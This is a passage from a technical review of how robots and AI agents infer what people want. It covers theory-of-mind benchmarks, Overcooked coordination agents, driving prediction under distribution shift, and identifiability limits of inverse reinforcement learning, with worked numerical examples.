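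Finally, 12 students did four of the household tasks on a computer. They finished 19.7% faster with the MindZero model than alone, compared with 2.6% for untrained Qwen3 and 23.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. This is good evidence that training on simulated people can produce a model that helps real ones. The difference between MindZero and Gemini wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show they are equally good. MindZero's speedup varied widely by task, from 7.6% to 37.5%. Its reported standard error of 6.3 points matches the spread across those four tasks, so it gives little information about how much people differ.

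### Predicting what a character will do next

*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) tested eight language models without further training, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which are newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Its method, MENTIS, takes a model through a fixed series of steps. The model describes the physical scene and what each character believes, wants and feels. It then works out what the target character can observe and predicts the physical and mental results of each possible action. The model scores those results, and a fixed rule picks the action with the highest score.

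The test consists of 448 short stories told in text, images or video. For each one, the model chooses a character's most likely next action from six options. The test therefore measures action prediction, though many stories require some understanding of what the character wants or believes. In one of the paper's examples, someone moves a woman's mug while she is looking away, and the correct prediction depends on where she thinks it is.

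Averaged over the eight models, the F1 score was 63.3% for direct answers. It rose to 74.6% when the models reasoned first, and to 77.9% when they reasoned six times and took a majority vote. MENTIS scored 87.9%, and people scored 98.5%. The newest models did only moderately better than older ones with direct answers, where scores ranged from 56.9% for GPT-4.1 to 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. MENTIS narrowed that gap, with GPT-4.1 reaching 84.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 90.7%.

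When Fei and Zhao removed the mental part of the description from MENTIS, its average score fell to 75.8%. They conclude that modelling mental states explicitly is essential for predicting human decisions. The drop probably overstates how much explicit modelling matters, because a model that only reasoned and voted scored higher than the reduced version of MENTIS. The voting model could still reason about what the characters wanted, though it wasn't instructed to list their mental states.

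Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Fei and Zhao also replaced individual steps with correct answers written in advance. The score rose from 90.7% to 94.2% with correct predictions of each action's outcome, and to 93.5% with a correct description of the current situation. The largest source of error was therefore predicting how the situation would change, which is the job of a world model. But as Jiang and Wang point out, the decisions belong to fictional characters. A right answer matches the author's idea of what the character would do, which may differ from what a real person would do.

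### Listed goals and predictable actors

All three methods chose from a limited set of answers. SMToM chose among 24 destinations and MENTIS among six actions. MindZero generated its own lists of goals, but in the household setting its instructions specified five types of task, 11 types of object and five target locations. If a person's goal were not among SMToM's 24 destinations, SMToM would still divide all its probability among them, and its output would not show that the true goal was missing.

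In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a language model proposes possible goals as a person steers a robot, and the robot compares the person's commands with what it would do to help with each one. If none of the goals fits, the robot stops assisting, and the language model uses the mismatch when it proposes new goals. This protects the person from some wrong guesses, but the robot can still assist with a wrong goal that happens to fit the commands.

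Most of the actors were also close to rational. SMToM's walkers took nearly the shortest route. The simulated people in MindZero's grid world almost always took the best step, apart from a random action 15% of the time, and those in the household followed a planner. Fixed rules generated their behaviour, as they did for the simulated cooks whose working speeds Mon-Williams and colleagues recovered. The scores therefore show that networks can recover a goal when it is among the options and actions follow from it in a regular way. They give little indication of how accurately the same networks would infer the goals of people who are tired, undecided or doing two things at once.

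A robot that plans also needs to predict how people will respond to it, which is different from predicting what they do. Suppose that in a robot's logs, the cook usually drains the pasta soon after the robot hands over the colander. The robot may have handed it over only when the cook was already lifting the pot, so the logs aren't evidence that handing it over earlier would help. To find out, someone has to vary the robot's action, ideally at random, and compare the cook's response with a forecast the model made beforehand.

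Jiang and Wang found only two works whose main evaluation compared such a forecast with a real person's response, and none among the 25 language-model papers they checked in full. One of the two studied trust in robots. The other studied an educational game and found that as its model got better at predicting how learners would respond, the teaching policy chosen with that model earned less reward.

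## How well does the inference carry over to unfamiliar people and situations?

A robot may meet people and situations that differ from the data it learned from, which researchers call a distribution shift. A new flatmate may have goals, habits or skills that nobody in the data had. A new situation, such as cooking in a holiday kitchen with the stove on the other side, can make familiar people act in ways the data doesn't include. People also respond to the robot once it starts to act, as when a cook learns to step around it, so recordings made before it arrived no longer describe them.

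### How a shift gets into a recurrent model

A recurrent model describes a new person in the terms it learned from earlier ones. Suppose its training data contain only corridor walkers who want A or B, all with $\beta = 1$. It then observes someone pacing while on the phone, who wants neither end but steps right 60% of the time. In 20 steps, this person typically takes 12 to the right and 8 to the left. The 4 extra steps right each multiply the odds on B by $e^2$, so the odds reach $e^8$ to 1 and the model gives B a probability of 0.9997.

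Watching for longer makes the model more confident. With enough data, its belief settles on the familiar type whose behaviour is closest to the person's:

$$g^{\circ} = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p_{\text{person}}(b) \,\|\, \pi(b \mid g)\,\big]$$

As with SMToM's 24 destinations, the belief alone doesn't show that the true goal is missing, but the model's prediction errors do. Its average log loss would be 0.37 nats per step for a walker who really wanted B. For the pacing person it is 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 from guessing.

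Errors in predicting a person's actions compound over an imagined rollout. Suppose the model predicts a familiar cook's next action correctly 95% of the time and a stranger's 80% of the time. A DreamerV3 rollout is 16 steps long. If errors are independent, the chance of predicting all 16 actions correctly is 44% for the familiar cook and 3% for the stranger. Many mistakes are harmless, but a serious one puts the imagined kitchen in a state that the real cook would never have produced. Later predictions start from that state, with no camera image to correct them.

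A planner makes this worse because it chooses the plan that scores highest, and so tends to pick the plans that the model overrates most. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 0, and the model's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will seem to be worth about 2.5. If the person is unfamiliar and the errors double, it will seem to be worth about 5.

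### Agents that had only played with themselves

Most of the evidence about new people comes from the game Overcooked. In the standard version, two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it for a shared reward. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used the game to test self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Self-play had produced agents that beat experts at Go and StarCraft, but in competitive games like these, a human mistake only helps the agent. In a cooperative game, a human mistake that the agent didn't expect hurts both players.

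The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and much worse with people. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually expected everyone to go round in one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

Carroll and colleagues compared these self-play agents with an agent trained alongside a model that imitated human players. The model had learned from about eight recorded games per kitchen. In a study with 60 people, the agent trained with this model scored higher than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smallest in kitchens where the model predicted people badly.

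A planner was also tested with simulated people in two of the kitchens. It did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but got stuck in loops when its model came from recordings of other people. A wrong model of a person can therefore reduce a planner's performance more than a trained policy's.

The study with real people also included the third kind of shift, because participants changed their behaviour in response to the agent. When an agent always took the same route, some participants learned the route and kept out of its way. This narrowed the gap in team scores between the agents, so a team's score can overstate how well an agent understands its partner. The imitation model couldn't represent this learning because it always responded to a given state in the same way.

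### Covering the variety of people

One remedy is to train with more varied partners. Fictitious co-play, a common method, trains several self-play agents and adds their earlier versions to stand in for less skilled players. But if every partner learns from the game's reward, they all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which onion soup is the most efficient dish, so every training partner makes it. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent spoils it. The paper therefore adds training partners with preferences that the game doesn't reward.

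Another approach is to train partners whose habits are incompatible with each other's. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced one such method, CoMeDi. In a user study in the ring-shaped kitchen, only CoMeDi's agent had a higher average score with people than an expert human partner did. However, CoMeDi did badly in a later test in a kitchen that also had tomatoes. Mixing onion and tomato strategies there can permanently ruin a pot. CoMeDi's way of choosing partners works against including partners of both types, so its agents never learned to use tomatoes.

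Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, ran that later test. Their own method, GAMMA, learns a continuous space of partners. An encoder reads a recorded game $\tau$ and outputs a latent $z$ for a player's style, and a decoder predicts that player's actions from $z$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\Big[\sum_t \ln p(b_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\Big] \;-\; \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\,\big]$$

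where $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. Afterwards, any $z$ drawn from the normal distribution gives the decoder a style to play, including blends of styles in the data. The agent trains with a newly drawn partner in every game. If a few recordings of people are available, the researchers fine-tune the model on them and draw $z$ from around the average human latent.

Random draws can spend a lot of training on partners the agent already plays well with. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, therefore added an adversary that searches the same space for difficult ones. With $V$ for the expected score of a pair, the adversary looks for a partner that maximises

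$$\text{regret} = V(\text{partner}, \text{partner}) - V(\text{partner}, \text{agent})$$

Suppose one simulated partner stands in a corner, scoring 0 with its copy and 40 with the agent, which does all the work. Its regret, the first score minus the second, is −40. Another partner makes tomato soup, scoring 100 with its copy but only 30 with the agent, so its regret is 70. In the experiments, an adversary that only minimised scores settled on partners like the one in the corner. An adversary that maximises regret instead favours partners the agent could learn to help. Because the decoder stays fixed, the adversary can't produce a saboteur, but it also can't find a kind of person the decoder can't imitate.

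Both methods prepare the agent for strangers but don't explicitly classify the stranger it meets. TALENTS does. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, introduced it, and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives a fuller account of the same user study. It divides a learned partner space into $K$ clusters and trains the agent to respond to each. During a game, every cluster predicts the person's next action, and the weights change according to how well they did:

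$$\tilde w_c \;\propto\; w_c\, p(b_t \mid z_c)^{\eta}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The second step gives every cluster a small share of the total weight, in case the person changes strategy. If someone in the corridor takes 20 steps right and then decides to go to A, ordinary Bayesian updating needs 21 steps left before it favours A. With $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, the weight on A never falls much below 0.01, so it takes only three steps left to favour A. In a simulated test where the partner changed halfway through a game, TALENTS recovered, while a version without the second step kept responding to the old partner and scored lower.

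The table shows how these agents did with real people. The "two-ingredient kitchen" is the one with onions and tomatoes.

| Agent | People | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, simulated data only | 80 | An agent trained directly on the same simulated partners | 88 against 64 in the two-ingredient kitchen |
| Liang and colleagues, with human recordings | The same 80 | The strongest earlier methods | 43% higher in the two-ingredient kitchen, 60% higher in a one-ingredient kitchen |
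| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 | Five methods, including GAMMA without human recordings | 38% higher in the two-ingredient kitchen, no significant difference from GAMMA in the other |
| TALENTS | 119 | GAMMA, and one agent trained on all the simulated partners | Significantly higher score than both |

This is good evidence that more varied training partners help agents work with strangers. Chaudhary and colleagues' 38% gain is less impressive than it looks, because they didn't compare their agent with the stronger version of GAMMA, which used recordings of human games. That version's results suggest that even 20 to 50 recorded games are valuable.

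As in other studies that measure task success, the scores show how well the agents do the task and are much weaker evidence that they infer what people want, especially since all the players want to serve soup. Participants did describe some GAMMA agents as adapting to them. One person began putting spare onions on the counter to save time and noticed that the agent started doing the same.

TALENTS also has a guarantee for unfamiliar partners, but it applies to predictions of their actions. The algorithm's loss measures only how well each cluster predicts what the partner will do, so the guarantee limits how much worse the agent's predictions can be than the best cluster's. It does not directly limit how few dishes the team might serve. The paper nevertheless claims that an agent that meets a truly new strategy will do no worse than the best response to the closest strategy in training. Even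 that response could spoil the soup if the closest cluster is an onion cook and the person is making tomato soup. The paper acknowledges that TALENTS can truly generalise only to people who behave like partners in its training data.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, a 2026 paper by some of the same researchers, trains a specialist agent for each cluster of partners. The method compares a general prediction of the partner's intentions with a prediction from each cluster, then uses the specialist for the closest match, even if that match is poor. It scored at least as well as a single general agent in six of seven kitchens when the whole kitchen was visible. But all the unfamiliar partners were artificial, and their training differed from that of the familiar ones mainly in randomly chosen bonuses for actions such as picking up a plate.

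### Making partners inside a world model

A learned world model could generate varied partners more efficiently, because the partners could practise in imagined games. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) tried this in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, using a model based on DreamerV3. The model's memory takes both players' actions as input, and its latent state has a shared part and a part for each player. New partners train in imagined games to score well with copies of themselves and badly with earlier partners.

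In a study with 40 people, an agent trained with these partners scored about as well as agents trained with partners from two older methods. The new method needed much less real play to produce each extra partner. So a world model can help prepare an agent for strangers, at least in a game whose rules the model has learned well.

The researchers then used the world model with two other ways of making partners, and tested the resulting agents with unfamiliar artificial partners. With fictitious co-play, the agent delivered an average of 6.18 dishes with the world model and 5.97 without it. With a method that rewards partners for acting differently from one another, the average was 3.38 with the world model and 6.25 without it. Loo and colleagues suspect compounding error. The reward depends on the probability that every earlier partner would have taken the same action in an imagined state,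 so one inaccurate probability can distort the total. They didn't test this explanation separately.

They also warn that a world model may steer new partners towards states it already predicts well, which would reduce the variety the partners are supposed to provide. For example, the model would have difficulty simulating a cook who uses the kitchen in an unusual way, so the agent would get little practice with such cooks.

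### New kitchens and new partners together

Most Overcooked agents are trained in one kitchen and then paired with new people in that same kitchen. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training one agent on many kitchens might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea in combination with varied partners. Its method, CECP, first trains a population of self-play agents across randomly generated kitchens, then trains a new agent to work with all of them.

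A small foraging game shows why it matters to vary both the partners and the target positions during training. The game has two targets, and two agents earn a reward when they stand on the same one. Agents trained with fixed target positions failed when the targets moved, even if they had trained with several partners. An agent trained by self-play with many target positions coped with new positions, but scored about half as much as CECP when both the positions and the partner were new.

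In Overcooked, agents trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 new ones, while CECP still worked. Zhang and colleagues then asked 73 people to play with CECP and five other agents in one of two kitchens. Four of the other agents had trained specifically for the kitchen being used, while CECP had never trained in either. But CECP had the highest average score, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

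CECP also has to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. Removing this task lowered the agent's scores with unfamiliar artificial partners. The predictions identified people's movements more often than chance, and were more accurate for players who scored more.

Linear probes of the memory could tell whether an artificial partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and they became more accurate as a game went on. CECP used this information. In one situation, it put its last onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled. With a weaker partner, it tended to go to a pot that already held two onions, which ensured that at least one soup started cooking. In games with people, the players whom the same probes classed as late-stage reported the most Overcooked experience on average, but the relationship was weak.

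Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the memory represents a partner's general skill, not their particular intentions. The new kitchens were also a fairly mild change, with the same pots, onions and counters rearranged for the same task. The results suggest that a model can learn to recognise a clumsy partner in an unfamiliar kitchen. It is still unknown whether the model could recognise there that someone is making pasta for the first time.

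### Other drivers' intentions

Driving offers much more varied situations and real people with their own goals. A car can't observe whether the driver ahead intends to turn, so a predictor usually outputs several possible paths with a probability for each. Researchers often score the predicted path closest to the real one by the average distance between the two. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a standard source of training data, contains more than 100,000 recorded scenes.

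*CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun et al., 2022) used that dataset to test whether predictors relied on the right features of a scene. Human labellers marked the road users that influenced a driver's behaviour, and the researchers then deleted the others, such as a parked car on a side street. A good predictor's output should barely change, but the tested models' prediction error changed by 25–38%. The models had evidently learned to use details that happened to accompany certain kinds of driving, and those details could be different in another city. The researchers explored several remedies, including randomly deleting irrelevant road users during training.

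*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) disputes how much this test reveals, finding that recent models were already partly robust to such deletions but had trouble with indirect influences. For example, a cyclist may make a van brake, which makes the car behind it brake too. A model that accounts only for the van could predict badly when the cyclist turns off.

Some recent driving world models represent intentions, but these are often the car's own, just as Dreamer's reward head predicts its own agent's reward. *World4Drive* (2025), which describes itself as intention-aware, generates several possible intentions for the self-driving car, predicts a future latent state for each, and selects among the resulting plans. It reported a 46.7% lower collision rate, but both of its benchmarks use recorded traffic that doesn't react to the car, so the result provides little evidence of how well the model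 predicts other drivers' responses.

Errors also compound in driving models. A traffic simulator typically learns to predict each road user's next movement from a recorded history, but in use it has to continue from its own predictions. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2025) trains a model on histories that the model partly generated itself. At each step, the method chooses whichever of the model's most likely movements is closest to the recording and continues from there. With this training, a model with 7 million parameters simulated traffic more realistically than one with 102 million from the same family. Much of the apparent need for a larger model therefore came from the mismatch between training and use.

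### When the car's own actions change the traffic

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that a predictor's accuracy on recorded data was a poor guide to how well a car drove when using it. The predictions affect what the car does, which affects what the drivers around it do. If the car starts to merge, for example, another driver may slow down, or speed up and close the gap. The predictor is then used in traffic that the recordings don't contain.

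It may seem enough to give the predictor the car's planned path as an extra input. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, whose work on collapsed driving latents appeared earlier, argue in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (2022) that this can make the predictor overconfident about the car's influence. Suppose half of all drivers let others merge. In the recordings, people merge 90% of the time when the other driver is making room and 10% of the time otherwise. Among the recorded merges, the share in which the other driver made room is

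$$P(\text{room} \mid \text{merge}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

A predictor trained on these recordings will treat a plan to merge as evidence that the other driver is making room. But if the car decides to merge without looking for room, and the other driver doesn't react, the probability that the driver is making room is still 0.5. Suppose a successful merge is worth 1 and a failed one is worth −3. Using a predicted probability of 0.9, the planner calculates an average gain of 0.6 from merging, when the actual result is an average loss of 1.0.

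This is the most serious of the three shifts for a planner, because its own search produces the misleading input. It can try plans until it finds one for which the predictor forecasts that everybody will give way. Collecting more recordings of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise. As with the robot handing over the colander, the data need to include actions that didn't depend on what the other person was already doing. Otherwise, the model needs to treat the car's plan as imposed from outside and learn separately how others respond.

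### Noticing that a person doesn't fit

Varied training makes fewer people unfamiliar, but it gives no warning when someone unfamiliar turns up. One source of warnings is an ensemble, a set of models trained separately from different random starting points. Where data are plentiful, the models should agree. Where data are scarce, they often give different answers, and a planner can lower a plan's score accordingly:

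$$\text{score} = \text{mean of the estimates} - \kappa \times \text{standard deviation of the estimates}$$

Suppose five models estimate the value of walking straight past the cook at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.23, so with $\kappa = 1$ the score is 0.37. If all five models estimate the value of waiting at 0.5, the robot waits. *MOPO* (2020), a method for learning from fixed recordings, uses a similar penalty on imagined rewards to keep the agent near states its models predict well. Its experiments used simulated control tasks without human partners.

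An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members share. If five networks have learned the exact posterior for corridor walkers with $\beta = 1$, they will all assign a probability of 0.9997 that the pacing person wants B. Five driving models trained on the same recordings will likewise all give 0.9 for the merge.

The person's own actions can provide a different warning. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, treat the rationality parameter $\beta$ as a measure of how well the model currently describes the person. The robot updates its belief about $\beta$ after each action:

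$$P(\beta \mid b_{1:t}, s_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(\beta \mid b_{1:t-1}, s_{1:t-1})\; \pi(b_t \mid s_t, g, \beta)$$

When someone's actions stop fitting the goal, the robot's belief shifts towards low values of $\beta$. The predicted paths then spread out, and the robot keeps a greater distance. The researchers demonstrated this with a small drone flying near a walking person. In the motivating example, the person walks around a spill that the robot doesn't know about. A robot with a fixed, high $\beta$ keeps predicting that the person will return to the direct route, and may fly into their path.

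The same calculation helps with the person pacing in the corridor. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and for A and B. After 12 steps right and 8 left, the probability that $\beta = 1$ falls to 0.6%. The robot then predicts that the next step will be to the right with probability 0.60, which matches how often this person steps right. This is a large improvement for a robot that only needs to avoid a collision.

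The robot's belief in B is 0.88, which is still high enough to cause a mistake. With the earlier payoffs, it expects preparing the room at B to be worth 0.53, although the person wants neither room. If the robot also considers $\beta = 0$, meaning that the person's steps are unrelated to either goal, its belief in B falls to 0.67 and the expected value of helping falls to −0.31. So the method can prevent the mistake, but only if the possible values of $\beta$ include one low enough.

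Lowering $\beta$ also has a drawback when people are merely careless, because the robot then needs more evidence before it helps them. A robot that loses confidence too easily will stay out of people's way and rarely help.

The warning also fails when an unfamiliar goal produces familiar behaviour. Suppose a third room, C, lies just beyond B, and the robot doesn't know that anyone uses it. Someone heading for C steps right every time, as a very reliable person heading for B would. The robot becomes more confident in its model with each step, and by the time the person walks past B, it has already prepared that room.

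## Can behaviour settle what an inconsistent person wants?

The robot that prepared the room at B for someone on their way to C had left C off its list of goals. Even with a complete list and enough time to learn to predict this person's every step, the robot might still be unable to infer what they want, because different goals pursued in different ways can produce the same steps. A goal is identifiable only if unlimited data could single it out.

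### Rational people are ambiguous too

People can do the same thing for different reasons. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much ambiguity this leaves even when the observer knows exactly how the person chooses. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, does not change which plan is best.

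A less obvious case is someone who gains 2 on reaching a window halfway to B and loses 2 on leaving it, in either direction. The corridor has no discounting, so the gain and the loss cancel on every complete walk. This person behaves exactly like someone who doesn't care about the window. The general form of this change, called potential shaping, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and adds the difference between successive states to the reward:

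$$R'(s,b,s') = R(s,b,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling, and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave the action's average reward unchanged.

This ambiguity matters once the environment changes. If someone locks a door just beyond the window, so that every walk to the right ends at the window, the person who likes the window gains 2 and the other person gains nothing. Behaviour in the old corridor could not have revealed this difference. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard methods can guarantee a correct reward function for an environment with different rules.

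Economists have the same problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare economists' methods with inverse reinforcement learning and find that the two fields use similar mathematics. Economists infer preferences partly to predict how people would respond to policies with no close precedent, such as a much lower tax on new cars in Denmark. Ambiguous rewards can still be useful. Google Maps inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%. A route planner mostly deals with the kinds of road it has learned from, so the ambiguity may rarely matter.

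Watching a rational person act under many different rules can reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) accept this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, but prove that the method can fail when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is.

### One walk, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi$, and any pair with $p(R) = \pi$ explains it perfectly.

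Suppose someone in the corridor steps right 88% of the time. Under Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$, a person who wants B would do this. But if $\beta$ can be negative, so that worse steps are more likely, someone who wants A would do the same.

| What the person wants | How they choose | Chance of a step right | How a robot could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Better steps are more likely, $\beta = 1$ | 0.88 | Prepare the room at B |
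| A | Worse steps are more likely, $\beta = -1$ | 0.88 | Turn them round and prepare the room at A |
| Nothing | By habit | 0.88 | Leave them alone |

Any given walk is equally probable under all three explanations, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative odds. A robot that starts with probabilities of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08 will still have those probabilities after 2,000 steps. The robot in the original corridor became 98% sure of B after two steps only because it had ruled out habits and negative values of $\beta$ in advance.

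People often act against what they want in less extreme ways than walking to B when they want A. Someone who wants to sleep, for example, may spend another hour on their phone, as they did the night before.

A researcher could test whether the person has a fixed habit of stepping right by moving B to the left end. If the person then walks left, they don't have that habit. They may want to reach B, they may have a habit of walking to wherever B is, or they may want to avoid B and reliably choose the action that serves that aim worst. Each test rules out particular explanations, but some version of these three always remains.

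Without any assumption about planners, behaviour cannot rule out any reward function, because for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. One such planner returns $\pi$ for every reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann also show how badly a helper could do as a result. Regret is the difference between the best achievable reward and what a policy earns. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, they find that for any policy $\pi$ the helper might follow,

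$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Regret}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi',\,R}\, \mathrm{Regret}(\pi', R)$$

Suppose preparing room B is worth 1 if the person wants B and −1 if they want A, and the reverse for room A. Preparing the wrong room then has a regret of 2. Doing nothing is worth 0, so its regret is 1 in either case, and no other policy can guarantee less. This bound covers every conceivable reward function, including absurd ones, so it is little guide to how well a robot with sensible assumptions would do.

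### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

The usual response to such a result is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. An explanation in which the person wants nothing and has a planner that always outputs $\pi$ takes hardly more code than $\pi$ itself. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because applying its planner to its reward function has to produce $\pi$.

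The empty explanation is therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. Another explanation, about equally simple, is that the person gets a point of reward for doing whatever they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Under this explanation, everyone is perfectly rational.

If the true explanation of a person's behaviour is the pair $(p, R)$, a planner and a reward function, then $(-p, -R)$ fits the behaviour equally well, where $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite. The second pair is also about as simple, because it adds only two minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from what they most want to avoid.

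These results assume a programming language that can express basic operations briefly. Someone could design a language that gives the right answer a one-character name only if they already knew the answer. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

The last part of the argument is the conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the empty one. The sensible account would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so an account of someone's biases includes judgements that their behaviour doesn't determine. But even if the conjecture is false and the sensible account is the simplest,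 its reversed version would be almost as simple.

People nevertheless work out what others want all the time, and often reach the same answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

A better world model doesn't supply them. In the proof, the observer already knows the rules of the environment and the person's complete policy, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. The competing explanations all make the same predictions, so training a world model can't favour one over another.

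Examining how a person reaches a decision would help in principle. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand and calls a bet by Bob, who is playing confidently. She may want the money, and call because she infers from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and call because she infers from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both lines of reasoning lead to the same call but use different information. To tell them apart, an observer would have to know what the variables in Alice's head refer to, which is close to the pointers problem.

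### Which mistakes about people are harmless?

A robot has to assume something about how people choose, and its assumption will never be exactly right. Let $g$ be the rule by which a person really turns rewards into behaviour, and $f$ the rule that the robot assumes. With unlimited data, the robot settles on a reward function $\hat R$ that satisfies

$$f(\hat R) = g(R^{*})$$

where $R^*$ is the true one. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate work out when $\hat R$ still leads to the right behaviour.

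A robot that assumes a person is Boltzmann-rational will still identify the best actions if that assumption is wrong, provided the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. The person's errors can otherwise follow any pattern. To rank all the other policies correctly as well, the robot can be wrong only about the value of $\beta$. If it instead assumes that people are perfectly optimal, its inferences are reliable only if that assumption is exactly right.

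This fits the corridor case, where a wrong $\beta$ changed the robot's confidence but never which goal it ranked most likely. Confidence still matters when evidence is limited, because an overconfident robot may help too soon.

The condition about best actions is also easy to break. The short-sighted walker in *Human irrationality* heads for the nearby reward every time, so the best action isn't the most common one.

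Errors about the discount or the environment can be much more serious. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the robot's assumed discount differs at all from the person's, none of the standard models can guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the person's true one.

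Suppose a person can go straight to B or stop at a café on the way. The robot assumes a discount of 0.99, but the person's is 0.98. Take any reward function that fits their behaviour, add $0.99x$ for arriving at the café and subtract $x$ for leaving it. By the robot's calculation, this changes the value of the detour by

$$0.99x - 0.99x = 0$$

so both reward functions fit equally well. By the person's own discount, the value changes by

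$$0.99x - 0.98x = 0.01x$$

With $x = 100$, the two reward functions differ by a full point on whether the café is worth a visit, and the robot has no evidence to choose between them.

A similar problem arises if the robot is wrong about what actions do. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery floor, on which someone who tries to go right moves straight right a third of the time and diagonally right otherwise. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right. Both change sign for movements to the left. On the slippery floor, trying to go right is worth 1 on average under both, since

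$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(2) = 1$$

The person therefore behaves the same way with either reward function. On a dry floor, the second would send them left. A robot whose world model treats the floor as dry will make the same inference whichever reward function the person has, so it must be badly wrong in at least one case. This matters for any robot that uses a learned model to predict the effects of actions, because no learned model predicts every effect exactly.

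Small differences in behaviour can also conceal large differences in preference. Someone who barely prefers B might step right 50.1% of the time, and someone who barely prefers A 49.9%. Their rankings are opposite, but a slight error in measuring their behaviour would make one look like the other. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward can guarantee that such errors won't happen. In this example, though, neither person would lose much from the mistake.

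These results all describe the worst case. Few people gain 99 points on entering a café and lose 100 on leaving. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the problems, provided that the true one is still included. A robot that only has to choose between "wants A" and "wants B" can get the discount slightly wrong without harm, but a neural network that can assign any reward to any situation doesn't have that protection.

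### Learning people's biases from data

A robot could try to learn how people choose instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people in small grids with seven squares that held rewards or penalties. Some planned optimally. Others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged how likely they were to slip. Each kind also had a version that chose actions with Boltzmann noise.

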